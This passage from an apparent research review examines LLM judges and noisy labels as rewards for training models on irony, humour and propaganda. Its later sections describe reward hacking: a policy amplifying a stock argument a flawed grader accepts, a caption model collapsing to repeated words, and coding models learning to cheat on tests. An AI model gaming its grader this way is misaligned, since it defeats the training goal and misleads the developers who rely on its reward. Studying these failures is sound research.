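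Two translation students who independently labelled 598 translations agreed at 0.90 on Gwet's AC1, a measure similar to kappa but less sensitive to one label being much more common. On the same measure, GPT-5.1's agreement with the human labels works out at about 0.40. The two figures cover different sets of translations, but the gap is large.

Ermakova and colleagues suggest that the judges may assume a translation contains a pun because the English original does. One could test this by showing a judge only the French translation. Another possible cause is sycophancy, since asking whether a text contains wordplay may encourage a model to find some.

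The same judges were too strict when asked whether a translation was good overall. Human annotators considered all the professional translations successful, but GPT-5.1 rejected 65% of them and Gemini rejected 58%. A judge's error rates on one question therefore may not hold for another, even when the texts are the same.

The researchers' alternative is a program that checks whether a translation contains any of the words that carry the double meaning in human translations. Across twelve real and simulated translation systems, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the share of successful translations. It is much worse at grading individual answers. It missed 40% of the professional puns when their own wording was removed from the reference list, usually because a translator had found a pun that nobody else had thought of. Such errors can average out when comparing whole systems,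 but GRPO rewards one answer at a time, so a policy would get no reward for an original pun.

### Judges that like off-topic jokes

*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2025 on *oogiri*, a Japanese game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. One prompt was to tear up a coupon and say one line, and a popular answer was that a funeral director shouldn't say "See you next time!" For each of 200 prompts, four people rated each of eight answers from 0 to 4, and the models rated the same answers.

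| Answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answer with the most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human answer with the fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| Popular answer to a different prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

The rank correlation between the models' and people's ratings was 0.27 for Claude, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.17 for Gemini. An average of four people's ratings is noisy, so even an excellent judge would have a correlation well below 1. But noise can't explain why the judges gave high ratings to the off-topic answers, which people found the least funny. Those answers had won votes as responses to other prompts, so the judges may have scored the joke without accounting for whether it fitted the prompt. A policy trained on their scores could learn to repeat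 one good joke for every prompt.

GPT-4.1 and Claude also rated Gemini's answers above the best human ones, while people rated them below the average human answer. Gemini rated its own answers about level with the best human ones. The judges gave deliberately serious answers low scores, so they could distinguish attempted jokes from serious answers. But they were bad at distinguishing good jokes from bad ones, which a reward for writing humour needs to do.

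### Picking the best of ten predictions

*BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* had a judge choose the best of ten predictions about how readers would interpret a text. This tested whether the judge could rank answers to the same prompt, as GRPO requires.

The test used all four datasets from the LeWiDi-2025 competition. The sarcasm dataset is Jang and Frassinelli's, with 7,036 replies rated from 1 to 6, and the irony dataset is the one in nine languages. The other two have 500 items each, with four annotators per item. One asks how closely two questions paraphrase each other, and the other asks whether one sentence implies another. For each text, the procedure was:

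1. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, wrote ten predictions of how readers' answers would be distributed, each with a list of reasoning steps.
2. A judge marked every step "great", "okay" or "bad", using instructions adapted from earlier work on mathematics.
3. A program gave each great step 1 point and every other step 0, then averaged the points.
4. The prediction with the highest average became the final answer.

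The researchers tried two judges, a smaller DeepSeek model and Qwen3-32B itself. The results below are for Qwen3-32B, which was slightly better at predicting individual annotators' answers. For irony, the distance is the gap between the predicted and actual share of readers who answered "ironic", so 0.26 means 26 percentage points. For sarcasm, it is the average number of points the predicted ratings would have to move on the six-point scale to match the real ones.

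| Method | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Same typical distribution for every text | 0.26 | 1.14 |
| One prediction from the model | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Judge's choice from ten | 0.26 | 1.01 |
| Average of all ten | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Perfect choice from ten | 0.11 | 0.51 |

The judge's choice was no better than a single prediction on either dataset. Averaging the ten predictions worked better. On irony, a single prediction was no better than giving the typical split for every text. Removing the dictionary definition of irony from the prompt reduced the distance by about 0.01, more than using the judge did.

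Comparing the judge with the perfect choice makes the judge look worse than it was. The perfect choice is made by checking all ten predictions against the readers' actual answers, so its score partly reflects luck. With only about five readers per irony text, even a judge that knew the true split was 60 to 40 would have an average distance of 0.17 on such texts, worse than the perfect choice's 0.11. Even so, there was plenty of room to improve on 0.26.

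In a second task, the model predicted each annotator's own label. On irony, a single prediction was wrong 43% of the time, the judge's choice 42%, and a majority vote over ten predictions 40%. Always predicting each annotator's most common label was wrong 30% of the time.

To rule out a programming mistake, the researchers ran the same method on two sets of mathematics problems. With ten attempts and the better judge, the rate of correct answers rose by 14% on one set and 18% on the other. They offer two explanations for why this improvement didn't carry over to disagreement between readers. First, the reasoning steps were often too vague to judge. One response about a sarcasm rating included the step "Assess the likelihood of different annotator interpretations", which could apply to any text in the dataset. Second, both the model and the judge wrote far less on these tasks than on the harder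 mathematics problems, where they wrote about ten times as much. They suspect that both habits come from training that concentrated on mathematics, code and logic. They see no reason in principle why judging steps couldn't work for interpretation.

A third explanation is that good reasoning often doesn't determine the numbers. In one example, Steve says he is quitting his job to travel with a woman he met the night before, and a friend bluntly tells him not to. The model correctly reasoned that most people would find the reply "not at all" sarcastic. It then considered giving that rating 70%, 80% or 90%, with the same argument for each. A judge that scores only the argument has no basis for choosing between them. A proper scoring rule would distinguish them easily because it compares the final percentages with real readers' answers.

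### Ratings of figurative language

*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 211 students on 240 short sentences, including sarcasm, idioms, jokes and slang. The students and models answered questions such as how sarcastic or concerning a sentence was, on a scale from 1 to 10. With the better of two prompts, the overall correlation with the students' average ratings was 0.76 for GPT-4, 0.71 for Gemma 2 and 0.30 for a small Llama 3.2 model. Among three Gemma models, the newest, Gemma 4, did best on sarcasm, with a correlation of 0.71.

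These correlations are much higher than those for humour, but they come from an easier test. The researchers averaged the ratings of all the sentences in a category and then compared the averages, so a model could score well by knowing what sarcastic sentences are like in general, even if it misjudged many individual ones.

A second analysis checked whether pairs of sentences that the students rated similarly also received similar ratings from the model. On sarcasm, the correlation was 0.59 for Gemma 3 and 0.71 for Gemma 4, and on slang it rose from 0.43 to 0.69. But on emotional sentences it fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the Gemma models. Newer models in a family may therefore judge one kind of language better and another worse, so a new version needs its own test.

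### A detector in place of propaganda experts

Early results on propaganda were poor. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could find six techniques in news articles. The best average F1 was 0.16, compared with 0.67 for a classifier trained on the task. With one prompt, GPT-3.5 found about half the cases of exaggeration or minimisation, but only 6% of the passages it flagged as such were correct. Some of its apparent false positives may have been real examples that the annotators missed, because one trained annotator often overlooks what another marks. The models are more than two years old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

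A small trained detector has since done much better on an easier question, whether a whole article is propaganda. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) tested the detector on 200 Llama 3.1 articles that three experts labelled independently. Kappa between the detector and each expert was 0.86, 0.91 and 0.97, while the experts' agreement with one another was 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha. The detector therefore agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

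But the test probably contained few borderline articles, because the researchers had prompted Llama to write articles either with propaganda or without it. Real newspapers publish plenty of articles in between. For part of the detector's training data, the researchers had also kept only articles on which at least two annotators fully agreed.

Agreement was lower on individual techniques. It was substantial for loaded language, moderate for four other techniques, and so low for "doubt" (questioning someone's credibility) that Jose and colleagues left that technique out of their analysis. Making the question less precise had already raised the technique detector's F1 from 0.30, when it had to mark exact phrases, to 0.82, when it only had to classify sentences.

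The remaining false positives suggest that it relied on emotive words without considering how the writer used them. It flagged "raw sugar prices are languishing at multi-year lows" as loaded language and "praying for our state following the earthquake" as flag-waving, an appeal to group loyalty. It could also mistake a reporter's quotation of an insult for name-calling. A test set for a propaganda grader should include many such sentences, since a policy trained to write neutral news reports would need to write sentences like these.

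The researchers used the detector to measure how well fine-tuning stopped Llama from writing propaganda on request. With the best method, the share of articles the detector classified as propaganda fell from 77% to 10%. Two people then checked 50 of the new articles without knowing the detector's classifications. One labelled 49 of them as not propaganda, and the other labelled all 50 that way. Repeating the human check after training is worthwhile because a grader that was accurate before may not still be accurate.

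### Why nine judges can be worth two votes

If one judge is unreliable, taking a vote among several works well when their mistakes are independent, because most of them are unlikely to be wrong about the same text. Voting works badly when the judges share a misconception. If they have all learned that "Great" followed by something tedious is sarcastic, a panel of nine will misread the consultant's remark as confidently as a single judge would.

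In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, label sentence pairs from ChaosNLI. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of the 100 people who had labelled the same pair.

The calculation starts from how closely the judges' errors coincide. If $k$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$ between pairs, the variance of their average error is

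$$\frac{\sigma^2\left(1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}\right)}{k}.$$

For $n$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}.$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli's figure for human annotators on the same items was 5.8.

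The panel's majority vote was correct on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or estimating their error rates with a statistical model, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

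The judges erred together only partly because some items were hard for everyone. Kohli deliberately included many items that divided people, but differences in difficulty, measured by how much the 100 people disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of the gap on the main dataset. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Panels can still help. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for products in online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts was more accurate than any single judge, although it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families. By Kohli's formula, a panel from one family could never be worth more than about 1.9 votes, while a panel whose judges all came from different families could approach 2.9. Adding a model from another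 developer is therefore usually better than adding another prompt for the same model.

Neither study tested irony or connotation, where judges might share errors more often or less often than they did in these studies. Developers can check which texts the judges both get wrong in the test set used to measure each judge's false positives and false negatives. A second judge that is slightly less accurate than the first but fails on different texts may be a better addition than a stronger judge that repeats the first one's mistakes.

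## How wrong labels change what the model learns

A grader's error rates, measured before training, give a first estimate of how much its mistakes will slow the policy down. Let $\alpha$ be its false positive rate and $\beta$ its false negative rate. Suppose for now that these chances depend on nothing except whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns $1-\beta$ on average and a wrong one earns $\alpha$, so the gap between them is

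$$J = 1 - \alpha - \beta.$$

GRPO scores each answer by how far its reward is from its group's average. If a share $c$ of the answers are right, the average reward is $\alpha + Jc$. Right answers score, on average, $J(1-c)$ above this and wrong answers $Jc$ below it. With a perfect grader, these gaps would be $1-c$ and $c$, so grading errors multiply the signal by $J$ before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

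A grader that accepts 60% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0, and the policy learns nothing from it on average. When $J$ is below 0, wrong answers get more reward on average than right ones, and training makes the policy worse. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reports this reversal in a small model trained to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards. The model's accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

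Their theory predicts that any positive $J$ leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect grader, only later, but in practice training stops at some point. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, report that the Python model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With a $J$ of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when the grader's errors were mostly rejections of correct answers and 14.6 when they were mostly acceptances of wrong ones. They add that GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model can keep the policy from reaching the predicted accuracy, so longer training may not close the gap.

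### Applying the formula to *iSarcasm*

Suppose a grader judges authors' intentions by the outsiders' majority labels for the *iSarcasm* test set. Oprea and Magdy's counts give these labels a false positive rate of 13.4% and a false negative rate of 29.9%, so $J$ is 1 − 0.134 − 0.299, or about 0.57. If the errors were random, training would need about 1.8 times as many steps as with perfect labels.

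That figure applies to a policy that writes tweets, which outsiders then label as sarcastic or not. It needs adjusting for a policy that reads tweets and answers "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic". With only two answers, a wrong label both rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one, so the error rate counts twice. $J$ is then 1 − 2 × 0.299 = 0.40 on the sarcastic tweets and 1 − 2 × 0.134 = 0.73 on the sincere ones, so the policy would get a much weaker training signal from the sarcastic tweets.

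The errors look worse when grouped by the outsiders' labels, which are all the trainer sees. Nearly half the tweets the outsiders called sarcastic were sincere, so training on those tweets would push the model away from the authors' meaning almost as often as towards it, and the two effects would nearly cancel. Nearly all the "not sarcastic" labels would push it towards that meaning.

### Errors that have something in common

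$J$ is an average over tweets, and when a tweet's stored label is wrong, the reward is backwards every time that tweet comes up. The effect on the policy depends on what the mislabelled tweets have in common. If outsiders misread fifty tweets because all fifty were deadpan, the errors all push the policy toward the same mistake. Errors with unrelated causes, such as a typo in one tweet and a football reference in another, push it in unrelated directions.

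Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured this difference in mathematics. They took one set of answers from a small model and corrupted the rewards in two ways. In one version they flipped rewards at random, and in the other they flipped about as many, but chose the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. They then compared each resulting update with the one that correct rewards would have produced. A score of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. The scores are estimates and can slightly exceed 1.

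| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors did not change the direction of the update, even when nearly a third of the rewards were wrong. At that error rate, errors that followed a rule turned the update slightly backwards.

A model learns from a whole batch of prompts at once, and each prompt contributes very little. Wilson and colleagues estimate that a prompt's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The correct labels in a batch of $B$ prompts share a direction, so their sum grows in proportion to $B$. The sum of unrelated errors grows like a random walk, in proportion to $\sqrt{B}$, so in a large enough batch it is negligible compared with the sum of the correct labels. Errors that share a direction also grow in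 proportion to $B$, so a larger batch doesn't reduce their effect relative to the correct labels.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a grading error *random* if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and *systematic* if it also depends on the question or on other features of the answer. The researchers built both kinds into a grader for arithmetic problems. Random errors delayed learning, as did systematically rejecting correct answers in English, which one model got around by answering in Chinese. Systematically accepting wrong answers was worse, and either kept accuracy below its normal level or made it collapse.

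A grader's error rate at the start of training didn't predict which would happen. One grader accepted any answer close enough to the true sum. Another accepted near misses on only one side of it, so it made fewer mistakes, but it did more damage because it pushed the model's answers steadily in that direction. A grader of irony that always errs towards "sarcastic" might likewise do more harm than one that errs more often but in both directions.

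### Why errors about irony are probably systematic

Raters' mistakes about sarcasm seem to follow patterns. Oprea and Magdy describe a study in which trained linguists from India relabelled tweets that Americans had already labelled. Indian and American annotators disagreed more than annotators of the same nationality did. If a project hires all its raters in one country, the policy will learn that country's reading of sarcasm from the labels, and disagreement between raters won't reveal the
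difference.

Models have their own patterns of error. Song and colleagues cite a benchmark on which models did worse on varieties such as Indian English than on varieties such as British English, with the largest drop in sarcasm detection. *Commander-GPT* (2025) lists typical errors in sarcasm detection, including reading exaggeration literally and treating any hashtag as a sign of sarcasm. One method missed the sarcasm in a tweet saying that a state welcome centre was "hopping today", which a reader can recognise only by knowing that such places are usually quiet.

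Clear labeling rules can make the remaining errors more random. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) argues that when a guideline covers nearly every text, most errors will be slips, but when it leaves gaps, coders fill them with their own reasoning, which will be wrong in consistent ways. Irony is hard to write rules for, so errors in labeling it are probably consistent.

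Wilson and colleagues measured the direction of a training update for mathematics, but none of these sources did so for irony labels. The *iSarcasm* figure of 0.57 should therefore be read as optimistic, because it assumes that errors are random and they probably are not.

### Contested texts may have too much influence

Another mechanism could make matters worse. It is an inference from separate findings, and none of the studies here tested it directly.

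A model trained with GRPO learns only from prompts where it gets some answers right and others wrong. Rad and colleagues calculate that it learns fastest when it is about equally likely to be right or wrong. For irony, those prompts may well be the remarks that people also disagree about, and a label is least trustworthy when its annotators disagreed.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagree with one another much more on texts that divide human coders. This is some evidence that a single model's answers also vary more on those texts, but the study compared different models, and GRPO depends on differences between several answers from the same one. A model could give the same answer every time to a remark that people disagree about.

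A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 90% of the remarks in a dataset are clear, the policy reads them correctly 98% of the time, and 2% of their labels are wrong. On the other 10%, which are contested, the policy's answers are split evenly, and 35% of the labels differ from what the author meant. With eight answers per remark, about 15% of the clear remarks and 99% of the contested ones will get mixed answers. The policy learns only from these remarks, and 16% of their labels are wrong, compared with 5% in the whole dataset. Variants such as DAPO, which replace groups of uniform answers with fresh samples, would fill whole batches with such remarks.

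Testing this idea would require a dataset with authors' labels and labels from many readers per text. During training, researchers would record how often the policy gives mixed answers on each remark and check whether that rises with disagreement among readers. They could then train two more policies. The first would use the author's label instead of the readers' majority label on contested remarks, and the second would do the same on an equal number of clear remarks. If the mechanism is real, the first should improve much more, even after adjusting for the number of labels that changed. If the policy gives mixed answers mostly on remarks that people find easy, such as jokes in an unfamiliar dialect, the labels it learns from are fairly good and wrong labels are less of a concern.

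### Tolerable noise and destructive noise

Published results on wrong labels seem to contradict each other. A survey by Gupta and Joshi describes an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions. The model still scored 72% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 76% when trained with clean rewards. Other studies in the survey report total collapse.

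Their explanation is that the structure of the errors matters more than the number. They use Egashira and colleagues' distinction between random and systematic errors, and add that a systematic false positive is *exploitable* if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce that behavior. Random errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors that the policy can't exploit tend to gradually reduce accuracy or do limited harm, while exploitable ones cause the plateaus and collapses.

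Random errors can still do harm. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, although the formula gives a $J$ of 0.4 and predicts slow progress. In another study from the survey, model judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, while judges with 92% or more improved it. Those thresholds come from a different task and may not apply here, but the outsiders' 83% in *iSarcasm* is close to the level that did harm.

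Earlier researchers had used a mathematics model's own incorrect answers as its training labels and reported little harm. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked those answers and found that at least 16% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program hadn't recognised an equivalent answer. They removed these problems and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769, all with wrong labels.

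The model trained on wrong labels ended up 8.5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than one trained on correct labels, and no more accurate than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. It also received 149% more reward during training than the model with correct labels, because it already tended to give the answers that the wrong labels rewarded. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". Even when it could try each problem several times, the model solved up to 6.1 percentage points fewer problems than it had before training.

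The two sets of results are compatible because their wrong labels reward different things. When an experimenter reverses the reward on a mathematics question, the policy earns a reward for any of hundreds of wrong answers, so no single mistake is reinforced much. In Zhu and Kang's data, all the reward goes to one mistake that the model already tended to make. The proportion of wrong labels also matters. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the loss was only 1.5 points.

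*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *active* wrong labels, which the model being trained sometimes produces as answers, from *inactive* ones, which it never produces. An inactive label mostly wastes a prompt, since no answer matches it and every answer earns 0. An active label rewards the mistake, so the model learns it. With 90% of the labels wrong, the model averaged 36.2 on mathematics tests when the wrong labels were inactive and 21.7 when they were active, compared with 24.8 before training. Irony looks closer to the active case, because nearly every wrong label is active when the only possible answers are "ironic" and "literal".

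Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and code. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Zhu and Kang's second experiment, in which models translated ordinary questions into database queries, comes closest to testing interpretation. The data contained real errors by human annotators, partly because the questions were ambiguous. The researchers checked 600 examples by hand and corrected 372. Models trained on the corrected set were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than models trained on the original. That is a reason to expect human labelling errors to matter for irony, though the reading of a joke can't be checked against a database as a query's result can.

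### When the model's majority answer becomes the label

Some methods use no human labels. The policy answers each prompt several times, and its most common answer becomes the *consensus label*. This can work well in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which only 37% of the consensus labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. The rewards were more accurate because, when a consensus label is wrong, most of the other wrong answers differ from it and so still correctly earn 0.

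That protection disappears when there are only two possible answers, and the rewards can't be more accurate than the labels. If most of the policy's answers wrongly call a remark ironic, every "ironic" answer gets 1 and every "literal" answer gets 0, so every reward is wrong.

Training on a wrong majority answer makes later majorities more likely to be wrong. Suppose the consultant who bills by the hour writes "Great, another two-hour meeting" and means it, and the policy outputs "ironic" 60% of the time. In a sample of nine answers, "ironic" will have the majority 73% of the time. If training raises the 60% to 70%, the majority will be wrong 90% of the time, and at 80% it will be wrong 98% of the time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop in mathematics, where false majorities become much more common as the problems get harder.

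Training on consensus labels can destroy nearly all of a model's accuracy. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small model trained on consensus labels for mathematics problems learned to answer "1" to almost every problem. Its reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44% to 2.4%, roughly the share of problems whose answer was 1. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar collapse on competition problems that the model nearly always got wrong. The model's answers grew more consistent until its accuracy reached zero. Consensus training on hateful memes did less damage, but the model still missed more hate after training than before.

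Wilson and colleagues give the best explanation of why consensus labels often work anyway. In their mathematics data, the majority's errors were no more alike across problems than random rewards were, so the errors cancelled out and the correct labels had the dominant effect on training. After 20 training steps, the majority was right on 13 of the 66 hard test problems it had previously got wrong, even though the model hadn't trained on any of them. Correct labels still worked better. On the full test, the majority answer was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training on consensus labels and 84.5% after training on correct ones.

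They expect consensus labels to fail where a model has a widespread misconception, such as taking all praise for tedious things as sarcasm. A model with this misconception will misread the consultant's remark, a tax lawyer's delight at a new tax code and a birdwatcher's delight at six hours in a hide, and each misreading will reinforce the others.

When a question has many possible answers, the consensus label can also rest on a small share of the policy's sampled answers. If a share $f$ of the answers match the label, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, so each matching answer gets a stronger push when the consensus is weak. Suppose a policy must choose among 23 propaganda techniques and gives "loaded language" in 4 of 16 answers, more than any other. Each of the 4 gets an advantage of +1.73. If 12 of the 16 had agreed, each would get only +0.58. *What If Consensus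 Lies?* (2026) therefore rewards a majority only when it is large and well ahead of the next answer. This stops accidental majorities from being rewarded, but a misreading that the policy makes nearly every time will easily meet both conditions.

### One misreading, from teacher to policy

Human labels don't break the loop if other models process them first. *Sarcasm-R1*, which trained separate reward models for language, context and emotion, had several such stages. A hypothetical error could pass through them like this:

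1. Three strangers see the consultant's remark without knowing who wrote it. They call it sarcastic, and that becomes the gold label.
2. The teacher model, GPT-4o, receives the label and has to justify it. It writes that nobody welcomes a two-hour meeting, so the praise must be mockery.
3. Three judges compare this rationale with a deliberately damaged version. They prefer it, correctly, because it is better argued. Whether the remark was sarcastic doesn't come into the comparison.
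4. A reward model trains on the pair and learns that "nobody welcomes this, so the praise must be mockery" is what a good rationale looks like.
5. The policy offers the same argument about the birdwatcher. That remark may have a correct label, but the reward model may still prefer the familiar argument.

By the last step, the error has spread from one mislabeled remark to others that were labeled correctly. It would take many wrong labels based on the same assumption to cause this, not just one among thousands. Strangers who label remarks without context are likely to make that many.

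Filtering the training data may not help much. *SarcasmReasoner* trained its policy only on the teacher's analyses that reached the labelled verdict. If the label is wrong, that filter discards the correct analyses and keeps the mistaken ones.

Some evidence suggests that a policy can pick up habits from its teacher. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding experiment in which models first imitated worked examples, 1.2% of which cheated on the tests. Two of the six models took up cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all, so a policy doesn't always pick up its teacher's faults. No study here traced a misreading of irony through a whole training pipeline.

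### Remedies and what they were tested against

If the error rates are known, one can correct the rewards. A reward of $(1-\alpha)/J$ for an accepted answer and $-\alpha/J$ for a rejected one gives right answers an average of exactly 1 and wrong ones an average of 0. With the outsiders' error rates from *iSarcasm*, those rewards would be 1.53 and −0.24. Such corrections have to be applied after GRPO's scaling, as do weights for rare labels. They can work well on errors that fit their assumptions. In one case from the survey, a related correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the grader was rejecting right answers because of their format. But a correction adjusts the strength of the signal without identifying which labels are wrong. Zhu and Kang gave one such method the true error rates, and it still did about as badly as plain GRPO.

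Another approach is to repair labels during training. Yang, Zhu and colleagues replace a label with the model's majority answer if that answer has consistently been the majority and its share is growing. In mathematics, the replacements were usually right, because models often begin to solve mislabelled problems through what they learn from other problems. For irony, the method might overwrite correct labels, because a misreading could also remain the majority answer and grow more common.

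Labels can also be cleaned before training. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses a statistical model that accounts for annotators' backgrounds to discard careless answers while keeping disagreements between groups. This suits irony better than a majority vote does, but a group that consistently misses an author's meaning would look the same as one with a legitimate view of its own.

| Remedy | Tested against | Result |
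|---|---|---|
| Correct for known error rates (Zhu and Kang) | The model's own mistakes as labels, in mathematics | Little or no gain over plain GRPO |
| Replace labels with a stable, growing majority (Yang and colleagues) | Active wrong labels in mathematics, 10% to 90% of the data | 3.9 points better on average |
| Train the reasoning but not the answer itself (*Don't Peek at the Answer*) | Collapse under consensus labels in mathematics | Reduced the collapse |
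| Separate careless annotators from dissenting groups (Ivey and colleagues) | Artificial annotations | Recovered the true labels better than older methods |
| Alternate with a trusted grader (Egashira and colleagues) | Systematic errors in arithmetic | One step in ten fixed plateaus, but preventing collapse took one in two |
| Correct the labels by hand (Zhu and Kang) | Human errors in database queries | 5.7 to 12.1 points better |

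The last two look most promising for irony because they bring in information that the policy and its judges don't already have. A trusted grader for irony would be the author or, failing that, readers who know the author and the situation. Their labels are expensive, but a project may not need many. In a study of consensus training that Gupta and Joshi report, real labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. For irony, a project could start with remarks that divide readers, but it would also need to label some that don't, because everyone may misread the consultant in the same way.

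Comparing the raters' labels with a random sample of authors' labels would therefore be worth doing first, to see whether the raters' errors have a pattern. If a simple classifier can predict from the text which remarks the raters will get wrong, the errors are systematic, and the policy can learn them too. The *iSarcasm* test set has only 76 disagreements between outsiders and authors, which is enough to find a strong pattern but not a subtle one.

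## How a model learns to exploit its grader

A grader's error rate can rise during training even if nobody changes the grader. Suppose a model judge scores explanations of why remarks are ironic. It accepts every wrong explanation that uses one stock argument, that praise for something tedious must be mockery, and rejects all other wrong explanations. Before training, 5% of the policy's wrong explanations use this argument, so the judge's false positive rate is 5%. If training raises that share to 60%, the false positive rate also rises to 60%.

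GRPO can cause this growth by itself. If 2% of the policy's answers use the stock argument, about 15% of groups of eight will contain at least one. When exactly one answer uses it and the other seven earn the same lower score, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and training makes the argument more common. The share of groups containing it rises to 57% when 10% of answers use it, and to 94% when 30% do. Once all eight answers in a group use it, GRPO has no signal to undo the habit.

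Reward hacking is a rise in the proxy reward without a rise in what that reward is meant to measure. It can happen without any intent on the policy's part, as long as the policy occasionally produces a flawed answer and the grader scores that answer above the alternatives.

### A humour judge that followed tone

The closest case to irony is a master's thesis on jokes, *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (Lange, 2026). Lange trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write captions for *New Yorker* cartoons from text descriptions of the drawings. Training began with SFT on the captions that readers had rated in the top 10%, then continued with GRPO.

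The reward had two parts. One was a humour judge, trained on pairs of captions to score the funnier one higher. The other was a formula that favoured captions that were improbable under the SFT model but still related to the cartoon.

On new cartoons, the judge picked the funnier of two captions 64.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its largest errors often involved tone. It scored short, conventional lines above captions with dialect, deliberate misspellings or odd typography, and it gave scores that were too low to jokes that depended on a detail in the drawing. It also gave lower scores to captions that still had their author's tag attached. When Lange removed the tags from 642 captions, 70.5% of the captions scored higher.

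GRPO barely changed the policy at the learning rate Lange settled on, and over 70% of its captions were identical to the SFT model's. A learning rate 100 times higher increased the judge's average score from 0.846 to 1.093, but the policy wrote the same caption for all 44 validation cartoons. In the runs that collapsed like this, the caption was a repeated word, blank space or a nonsensical sentence.

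The training code seemed to work, since a test reward for captions above a minimum length rose by 26%. Lange also added degenerate captions to the judge's training data with a score of zero. The judge learned to recognise those examples, but still scored some repeated-word captions above real ones and became worse at ranking human captions.

Lange had 46 participants rank three captions for each of 20 cartoons. Of the 920 rankings, 66.4% put a human-written caption first, 18.9% the SFT model's and 14.7% the GRPO model's. In direct comparisons, people preferred the SFT model's caption to the GRPO model's 51.8% of the time, which is not a significant difference.

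The judge scored the SFT captions above human ones about 60% of the time, while people preferred them only 25% of the time. Part of that gap arises because participants saw only highly rated human captions, while the judge's comparison used a wider sample.

The evidence of reward hacking is the collapse at higher learning rates, where the policy used one repeated word as the caption for 44 cartoons. Those captions are clearly bad, even without human rankings. The human rankings tested the policy trained at a lower learning rate, which had barely changed, so they aren't evidence of hacking. They show that the reward gave that policy nothing useful to learn.

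In a second task, the model replaced one word in a news headline to make it funny. The judge often gave high scores to words that were out of place, whether or not they produced a joke. The policies also overused a running joke about Donald Trump's hair, even in a headline about the arrest of a terrorism suspect. The SFT model already had this habit, but one of the joke's usual words rose from 82 uses to 126 after GRPO with the formula as the reward. A similar judge of irony might accept any mismatch between a remark and its situation, and so label a remark ironic when the consultant who made it really does enjoy long meetings.

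### Comparing proxy and reference rewards

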